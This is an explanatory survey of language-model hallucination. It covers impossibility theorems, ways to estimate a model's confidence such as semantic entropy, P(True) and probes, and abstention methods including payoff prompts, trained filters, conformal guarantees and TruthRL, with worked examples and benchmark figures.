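People who ask a chatbot for a birthday don't state a penalty for errors, and the right penalty depends on why they are asking. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday is usually harmless but could cause harm if a hospital needs it to verify a patient's treatment. OpenAI's researchers agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark. They reply that even an arbitrary threshold makes grading objective if the instructions state it. Kalai adds in his lecture that changing the rubrics of standard tests could teach models to say "I don't know". Stating a threshold is a reasonable solution for testing, but in ordinary use someone still has to choose a default.

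Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that error penalties ignore how a model divides its remaining probability. Suppose two models both give 40% to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. One puts almost all the rest on wrong options, while the other puts 39% on "I don't know". Burns's score is

(probability of the correct answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know"),

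which gives the first model −0.19 and the second +0.12. Burns tested six models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

The score does show a difference that accuracy misses, but training on it has much the same effect as a penalty of 1. A model gets its best expected score by putting all its probability on an answer if it is more than 50% sure of it, and on "I don't know" otherwise. A model trained to maximize the score would therefore lose the degrees of confidence that the score is meant to measure.

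Some errors occur because a model represents a problem badly. OpenAI's researchers give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two endings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

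In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Language models receive words as fragments rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counted correctly by spelling out the word. Better scoring might have led V3 to abstain, but R1 got the right answer because it used a better method.

False statements in training data are a separate problem. The theorem assumes error-free text, so its lower bound holds without them, and the researchers expect real data to raise error rates. A model that has learned a popular myth may be highly confident in it and repeat it in both samples, in which case neither an open rubric nor the two-answer check would help. The researchers note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

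Search can supply missing facts, but if it finds nothing conclusive, a test that scores only accuracy still rewards a guess.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala published "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" in 2024. The following year, OpenAI called the claim that hallucinations are inevitable a misconception, because models can abstain. The two positions are compatible because "calibrated" in the 2024 title refers to how often a model writes certain text. A base model calibrated in this sense writes the statements it considers likely about as often as they appear in its training text. If that text usually gives a date when it mentions a birthday, the model usually will too, whether or not it knows the date.

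A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and Horokh and Rizzo show why this doesn't contradict the theorem. The model outputs that sentence far more often than it appears in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound on errors falls to about zero. Its text is badly calibrated, but it hasn't misstated its confidence in any answer.

A base model can also keep its calibrated probabilities while a separate rule decides what to tell the user. If the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, the rule can answer "I don't know" instead of picking one. Under the theorem, any system that avoids such errors must stop imitating its training text, and the combined system does. OpenAI's researchers give the extreme example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and abstains on everything else. In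 a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

To make no errors, a language model would have to decline many questions. A perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever it is at least 90% confident may still be wrong up to one time in ten. Stating its confidence keeps it from presenting those answers as facts, but it can't avoid every error unless it answers only when it is certain.

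Another argument for inevitability is about what any computer program can do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) start with a list of language models and a list of questions. They define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. They can make every model wrong about infinitely many questions by having each correct answer differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The list can include every model that runs within a certain kind of time limit, and a program can compute the correct answers.

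The proof allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. It also defines the correct outputs specifically to contradict the models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but questions its practical importance, since computers are very useful even though there are infinitely many functions they can't compute. A model may get infinitely many questions wrong that almost never come up. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents its own impossibility theorem, notes that the "negligible" result requires training data of sufficient quality and quantity. Models don't have such data for rarely mentioned birthdays.

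Allowing abstention changes what computability theory rules out. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a system that may answer yes, no or "abstain". It can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without error. When asked which statements are provable in a consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every statement the theory refutes, even if it may say anything about the rest. Such a program would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by computation, which logicians have proved impossible.

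For such questions, a program that never errs must leave some answerable ones unanswered. Imamura notes that this limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and that the theorem doesn't establish how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't apply to finite sets of questions, such as the birthdays of everyone now alive, because a program could in principle look up every answer in a table.

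## Getting a probability out of a language model

Following an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 75% confident" requires an estimate of confidence to compare with 75%. A language model's next-word probabilities aren't probabilities that its statements are true, so researchers have developed several other ways to estimate this confidence. These methods require different amounts of access to the model.

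| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | The chat window | A few more words |
| Compare several answers | The chat window | About ten more answers, plus comparisons |
| Read the probability of "True" | The model's output probabilities | One short question |
| Train a probe | The model's internal activations, and answers marked right or wrong | Almost none |
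| Treat the weights as uncertain | The weights and training data | Several runs of the model |

### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did much of the early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. A single letter stands for the whole answer, so differences in wording don't matter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse because the model was biased against choosing it.

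Post-training usually includes training on human preferences, which moves probability towards the answers with the highest reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way looked badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that correction lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

Newer models still lose calibration in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training itself, and the rest from presenting the question as a chat.

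### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct. This measures what the model writes about its confidence, and it takes almost no extra computation.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the percentages a model states could be better calibrated than the rate at which it repeated its most common answer in ten attempts. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the repetition rate. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's ECE on science exam questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it fell from 0.389 to 0.203, which is still a large error.

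The usual failure is overconfidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Recalibration can't make these numbers much more useful, because they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Some larger models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro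 Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models tested. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so a model could improve its score just by getting the mathematics right. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. The best models were somewhat underconfident about the unknowable facts, stating 25% but guessing right more often than that.

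Researchers have begun to trace where the stated number comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) blocked and altered parts of a model's internal processing. The results indicated that the model gathers information about its confidence just after writing the answer, then retrieves it when asked for a number. This information reflects more than the probabilities of the words in the answer.

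However, a model may contain a good estimate of its accuracy and still state a different number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in a model's internal activations that carried well-calibrated information about accuracy, and another, almost perpendicular to it, that corresponded to stated confidence.

### Comparing several answers

The two-answer check from OpenAI's experiment can be extended to more answers, sampled with enough randomness that they can differ. This measures how concentrated the model's answers are. Invented facts tend to vary, like the three dates the chatbot gave for Kalai's birthday.

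Because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to judge whether one answer implied another. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The researchers then calculated the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form it is

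H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a scientist's birthday. Six say 3 May, three say 13 May and one says 5 March. The semantic entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90.

If all ten answers are 3 May, the split is 10-0-0. That date has a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different dates would give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

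An agent needs past answers marked right or wrong to convert entropy into a probability. It can use the share of the largest group, here 60%, directly as a probability, but that share doesn't reflect how the other answers are divided. A split of 6-1-1-1-1 has the same largest share as 6-3-1 but a higher entropy, 1.23.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC was 0.790, so it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a fifth of the time. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.691.

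The main drawback is the amount of computation required, especially for long texts. To check GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the researchers divided the texts into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, although both were acceptable. Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give that answer all ten times in 35% of cases.

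*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share of answers in the largest group is calibrated. It generally was for base models that answered directly. When about 70% of their answers agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. The share was not reliably calibrated for post-trained models, or for base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

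Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the same kind of argument that OpenAI's researchers used for pretraining. They argue that a base model should already have made any easy adjustment that helps it predict its training text. If its most common answers each made up 70% of its responses to a question but were right only 60% of the time, it could predict the text better by giving slightly less probability to every wording of those answers. The model can do this only if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is harder if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Post-training rewards something other than predicting text, so it can undo the calibration. The researchers have proved only parts of this explanation, but they used it to correctly predict which kinds of model and response would be calibrated.

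### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Suppose the scientist was born on 4 May, but the model has learned 3 May from its training text. It gives the same wrong date ten times, so the entropy is 0 and the largest group has a share of 100%. A model that had learned the correct date would get the same scores. A method based only on agreement can't distinguish the two models, even with a hundred answers from each instead of ten, because it never checks the answers against the facts.

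Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Their claim doesn't cover consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data.

A model can also make confident errors when it has learned the right answer. *HACK* (2025) studied hallucinations about facts the models otherwise knew. The models made 9–43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompts and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recurred across settings, so changing the prompt won't reliably expose them.

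### Reading the probability of "True"

A model can also judge an answer after writing it. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measured the probability it gave to "A" as the next token, which they called *P(True)*. Reading this number directly requires access to the model's output probabilities, but a user can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers "A".

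P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer being true. In principle, it could be low for an answer that the model gives every time, while agreement methods would score that answer highly. But if the model learned a falsehood from its training text, it may have no better information for evaluating the answer.

Without examples in the prompt, the base models' judgments of their own answers were poorly calibrated, and P(True) was typically close to 50%. With 20 examples, the judgments were reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped, particularly for short answers.

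Post-trained models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in either the model's reply or the user's message. When the answer appeared to be the model's, P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher, stated percentages were 18 points higher, and ratings in words such as "very high" were 27 points higher on the same scale. Presenting the answer as the user's is a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

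The evidence is mixed on whether P(True) is better calibrated than a stated percentage. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated percentages were better calibrated on trivia questions, with an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.164 for P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse for six post-trained models in chat format, with an average ECE of 0.61 for percentages and 0.29 for P(True).

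Much of this disagreement may come from differences in how the models were tested. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer that the model chose, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of every question, three of which were wrong. A model that says "90%" about everything will look well calibrated on answers that are usually right, but poorly calibrated when three-quarters of the options are wrong. The models also differed, and Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. In their tests, P(True) had an average AUC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy.

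### Training a probe on the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, as the model processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from these activations. To build a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations at a chosen point, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then usually fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct.

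A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model writes it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each programming task. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUC of 0.881. Using only the length of the task description gave an AUC of 0.657, so task length doesn't fully explain the probe's performance.

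Probes take little compute to run because, as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains, they need only a single pass through the model and no repeated sampling. Most of the work is in collecting the marked answers. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial chatbot generally don't have.

A probe measures whatever distinguished right answers from wrong ones in its training examples, and this may not carry over to other subjects. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an entire model, rather than a probe, to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on trivia, the model's AUC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It predicted a low probability of success on nearly every passage. When they added examples of that task to the training, the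 AUC rose to 0.853.

Later work found similar failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which negating statements lowered a probe's accuracy by roughly 20%. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrases and typos can also affect probes. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) offers a geometric explanation: the directions that indicate correctness on different tasks are nearly perpendicular, so a probe that follows one gives little information about correctness on the other tasks.

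*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so it doesn't need answers marked right or wrong. This replaces repeated sampling with a single pass, but a probe that predicts agreement between samples will also miss false answers that the model gives consistently. A probe trained on correctness could do better in principle, because its training examples include confident errors marked as wrong. However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple kind of "truth" found in activations as consistency with most of the model's training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true.

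### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested how far training on correctness overcomes this problem. They used ten fairly small open-weight models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, making five question sets. No topic appeared in both the training and test questions. Ophthalmology, for example, appeared only in the medical test.

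For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which they called its accuracy on that question. They then added a small set of weights and a final linear probe to a copy of the model, and trained the copy to predict this number before answering. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so an agent would have to run it separately from the original.

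Before training, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with accuracy (r = 0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73, and it improved for every model and question set. Some of the improvement may have come from reading a probe instead of asking the models for a percentage.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which they defined as

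1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 95% to one of four options and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.82 whether that option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.95 in one case and about 0.02 in the other.

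On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.81). It was high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although accuracy was often lower because the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic questions with four options, confidence correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency).

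The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, which were much closer to its training questions of easy additions and harder multiplications. To check whether this closeness mattered, the researchers tested every trained model on all five question sets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on all the test sets.

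The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely its predicted confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, they learned to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model first learns to estimate how concentrated its own answers are, a skill that works on any subject, and then learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, something an outside observer could also learn.

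A probe at the end of the network might simply pick up the answer probabilities, which the model calculates from the same activations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle. Its average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and it largely stopped following accuracy on arithmetic, but it still followed consistency.

Given these results, it seems less likely that training a model on some subjects will teach it to recognize its confident errors in others. A developer who wants reliable confidence estimates on medical questions should train and test on similar medical questions. The study covered only multiple-choice questions that models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers had compressed the models to save memory. Larger models that reason before answering might behave differently.

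### Uncertainty over the network's weights

The most direct use of Bayes' rule treats the model's *weights*, the parameters that training adjusts, as unknown. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) motivates this by noting that training the same network several times on the same data gives different weights. A *Bayesian neural network* therefore starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses the data to calculate a posterior. To answer a question, it can draw several sets of weights from the posterior and compare or average their predictions. If the predictions disagree, the training data left the answer uncertain.

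*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. It hasn't become routine for large models because calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible. Even a simple bell-shaped approximation must describe how every weight varies with every other. For a network with a million weights, that takes a table of a trillion numbers, and a language model may have hundreds of billions of weights. Running several versions of the model for every answer would add more computation.

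In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) reduce the problem by considering only a few directions in which the weights can change. They start from a trained network, find the directions in which changing the weights would raise the training error fastest, and put a bell-shaped distribution over changes in those directions. They also depart from the standard form of Bayes' rule by weighting the data by the average error instead of the total. Under the standard form, more data narrowed the distribution so much in the main directions that their method needed many more directions to avoid overconfidence.

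A network of about a million weights was trained to predict the strength of concrete. Three directions were enough for its 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of the held-out measurements, while the standard form's intervals contained only about 60% of them with 50 directions. But the researchers chose the number of directions by checking these same measurements, so the 90% figure doesn't come from an independent test.

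Edeling and Coveney's largest test used a model with 1.6 million weights that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. When they varied its weights in three directions, the number of valid molecules out of 10,000 fell from 8,692 to 4,435. The experiment measured how sensitive the model was to such changes, and they didn't expect it to improve the model's probabilities. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work. For those models, an existing method already limits the calculation to the small set of weights added during fine-tuning. Highfield (2026) points out in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that Edeling and Coveney's method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

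Even an exact posterior over a model's weights would miss some confident false answers. The posterior describes which weights fit the training data, so if the training text consistently gives the wrong birthday for someone, nearly all the plausible sets of weights will give that birthday too.

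## Using confidence to reduce fabricated answers

A confidence estimate prevents fabricated answers only if it is used. A developer can tell the model how heavily errors are penalized and let it decide when to answer, filter out low-confidence answers before they reach the user, or train the model to abstain or to report its confidence honestly. These methods mostly change which answers reach the user and add little to the model's knowledge. Tests must therefore count the correct answers they withhold as well as the false ones they block.

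### Telling the model the payoffs

The easiest method changes only the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an error would lose 1 point, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4 points. They also asked the models to state their confidence and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average. This exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%, so a model should answer in that case.

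The researchers compared this prompt with a simple filter that releases only the answers with the highest stated confidence. They set the filter to release the same share of answers as I-CALM. The questions came from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts.

| Model | Errors with no special instructions | Coverage of both methods | Errors among answers, simple filter | Errors among answers, I-CALM |
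|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 56% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 71% | 33% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 45% | 57% | 52% |

I-CALM was clearly better than the filter only on Llama, the weakest of the three models, and was slightly worse on GPT-5 mini. Both methods were more predictable than just telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama answered 0.2%.

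When a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had abstained on the right questions. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Without the request for a stated confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers.

A model with calibrated probabilities that maximized its expected score would be wrong on less than 30% of the questions it answered, but all three models were wrong more often. Another test suggests that GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating expected scores. Raising the announced penalty from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence it required before answering to 99.4%, but the error rate among its answers hardly changed (41.8% before and 42.5% after). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points should have stopped it from answering anything,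 because a correct answer still earned only 1. It abstained more often but still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

Telling a model the payoffs therefore seems to work as a general hint to be careful. A company that tells its assistant that an error would cost $10,000 can't rely on the assistant to apply the corresponding confidence threshold. It is safer to get a probability from the model and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold.

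### Filtering a fixed model's answers

Terven and colleagues tested whether a trained filter could do better than a model's own confidence. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The basic filter used P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true, after a logistic correction. The trained filter, called a *selector*, was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights trained to judge answers. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, four for each of 2,000 questions. Both filters judged the same answers from the original model and released those with an estimated probability of being right above a threshold of 65% or 85%.

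| Questions and threshold | Basic filter: coverage | Basic filter: errors among answers | Selector: coverage | Selector: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, both thresholds | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, both thresholds | 10.7% | 63.6% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
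| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

In the combined TriviaQA results, the selector answered more questions than the basic filter and made fewer errors. At the 65% threshold, however, it released about as many answers, with fewer errors. Almost all of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the basic filter had released only two.

The researchers gave each released answer 1 − t points if it was right and −t if it was wrong, where t is the threshold, and gave abstentions 0. The selector raised the average TriviaQA score from 0.024 to 0.042, with a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026 for the improvement. It was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. When the researchers used the same 8,000 marked answers only to refit the correction to P(True), the score didn't improve, so the selector must have learned something about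 the questions and answers that P(True) didn't capture.

The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where the researchers used it without retraining or recalibrating it. To break even at the 85% threshold, it could get at most 15% of its answers wrong, but it got 33.8% wrong. Its average score was −0.012, better than the basic filter's −0.031 but worse than the 0 for always abstaining. It still ranked the answers fairly well (AUC 0.787), so much of the problem was that its probabilities were too high for the new questions.

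Part of the poor result comes from the grading errors mentioned earlier, which affected 40 of the 150 responses the researchers reviewed. Correcting those errors raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so the test doesn't show whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining on those questions. The corrections hardly changed its advantage on TriviaQA.

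### What conformal abstention guarantees

A developer may prefer to set a limit on errors, such as 5%, and let a method find the threshold. *Conformal* methods do this using a calibration sample, a set of questions whose answers are known. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measured a model's confidence by how many of ten extra answers agreed with its main one. With n calibration questions and an error limit α, their method chooses the lowest confidence threshold for which

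(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 questions and a 5% limit, the threshold may release up to 24 wrong answers from the sample. The method then guarantees that, for a new question,

P(the system answers and is wrong) ≤ α.

To see why, we can add the new question to the sample, which makes 501. Even if the system gets the new question wrong, the chosen threshold releases at most 25 errors out of 501, just under 5%. Someone who knew all 501 outcomes could pick the lowest threshold that stays within the 5% limit. That threshold can't be higher than the chosen one, and a higher threshold never releases more errors, so the chosen threshold is at least as safe for the new question. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 501. Its chance of being a released error is therefore at most 5% under the lowest threshold, and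 no higher under the chosen one.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor. If the model confidently repeats falsehoods, those errors also appear in the calibration sample and raise the threshold, which lowers coverage.

However, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, it meets a 5% limit even though half its answers are false. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low. A developer can instead use a method that gives a safe threshold for 90% of samples. With 500 questions, the simplest such method adds a margin of 4.8 percentage points, which leaves only 0.2 points of a 5% limit, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe tighter methods.

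The guarantee also depends on the grader's accuracy. For one dataset with long answers, the researchers used a language model to judge whether answers matched the reference. After checking 100 of its judgments by hand, they concluded that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

Users see only the answers a system gives, so they would probably care more about a limit on selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Such a limit is harder to guarantee. Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of errors, but it can raise or lower the error rate because it can also add correct answers. A developer who tries every threshold and keeps the lowest one that meets the limit may choose one that looked safe only by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which such a rule exceeds the limit, in *Stability-Compensated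 Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*.

Their own method starts from a strict threshold known to be safe, then relaxes it by a limited amount that depends on the safety margin. This margin is the coverage at the strict threshold multiplied by the gap between the error limit and the actual error rate. Suppose the agent answers 20% of questions at the strict threshold with a 4% error rate, and the limit is 10%. The margin is then 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. With 1,000 calibration questions, one of their formulas lets the developer relax the threshold far enough to accept at most seven more of them, which adds less than one percentage point of coverage. The method was also conservative in their experiments when the margin was small.

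Some abstention is unavoidable if a model is often wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. The best possible filter would decline only wrong answers. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the filter declines a share d, the remaining errors make up (μ − d)/(1 − d) of the answers. Keeping this at or below α requires

d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

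The five models in Kotte's calculation were wrong on 80% of NQ-Open questions on average. To reach a 10% error rate on the questions they answer, even a perfect filter would have to decline 78% of the questions. Real filters have to decline more because they can't identify every error.

Conformal guarantees also fail when the questions change. Kotte calibrated abstention thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, on which the model's error rate without abstention was above the guaranteed limit. With the thresholds applied, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

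A developer may also want a guarantee that the system won't abstain too often. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees on both the probability of answering and the probability that an answer is correct. It reports that 75% of the answers were correct.

### Training a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. A model that maximizes this reward answers only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

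TruthRL compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one fabrication. If both scored −1, neither would be above average, and the model would learn nothing from them. TruthRL scores the abstention higher, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention scores below it, and training favors answering.

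The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets that it answered without access to documents. The researchers trained it on questions from only one of the four.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Trained with errors and abstentions both scored −1 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |

Most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Accuracy fell more for another model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 23% to 19%, while its errors fell from 61% to 13%. When the researchers supplied relevant documents, TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy from 38% to 44% and cut its errors from 54% to 19%.

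Even so, Llama was still wrong on about 40% of the questions it answered without documents. That is consistent with the reward, which favors answering whenever confidence is above 50%. A developer who wants more caution can reward abstention. The researchers tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points for abstaining, which set the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. At those thresholds, the model with documents abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions in the training benchmark and was wrong on 27%, 19% and 16%.

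They concluded that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they scored the models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which is exactly what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. A hospital that considers errors much worse than abstentions might reasonably prefer the more cautious model.

TruthRL builds one threshold into the model. Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, using four training recipes, each run three times. Before training, the model answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions when given a threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. After training with the best recipe, it answered 28% of the questions, and 22% of its answers were wrong.

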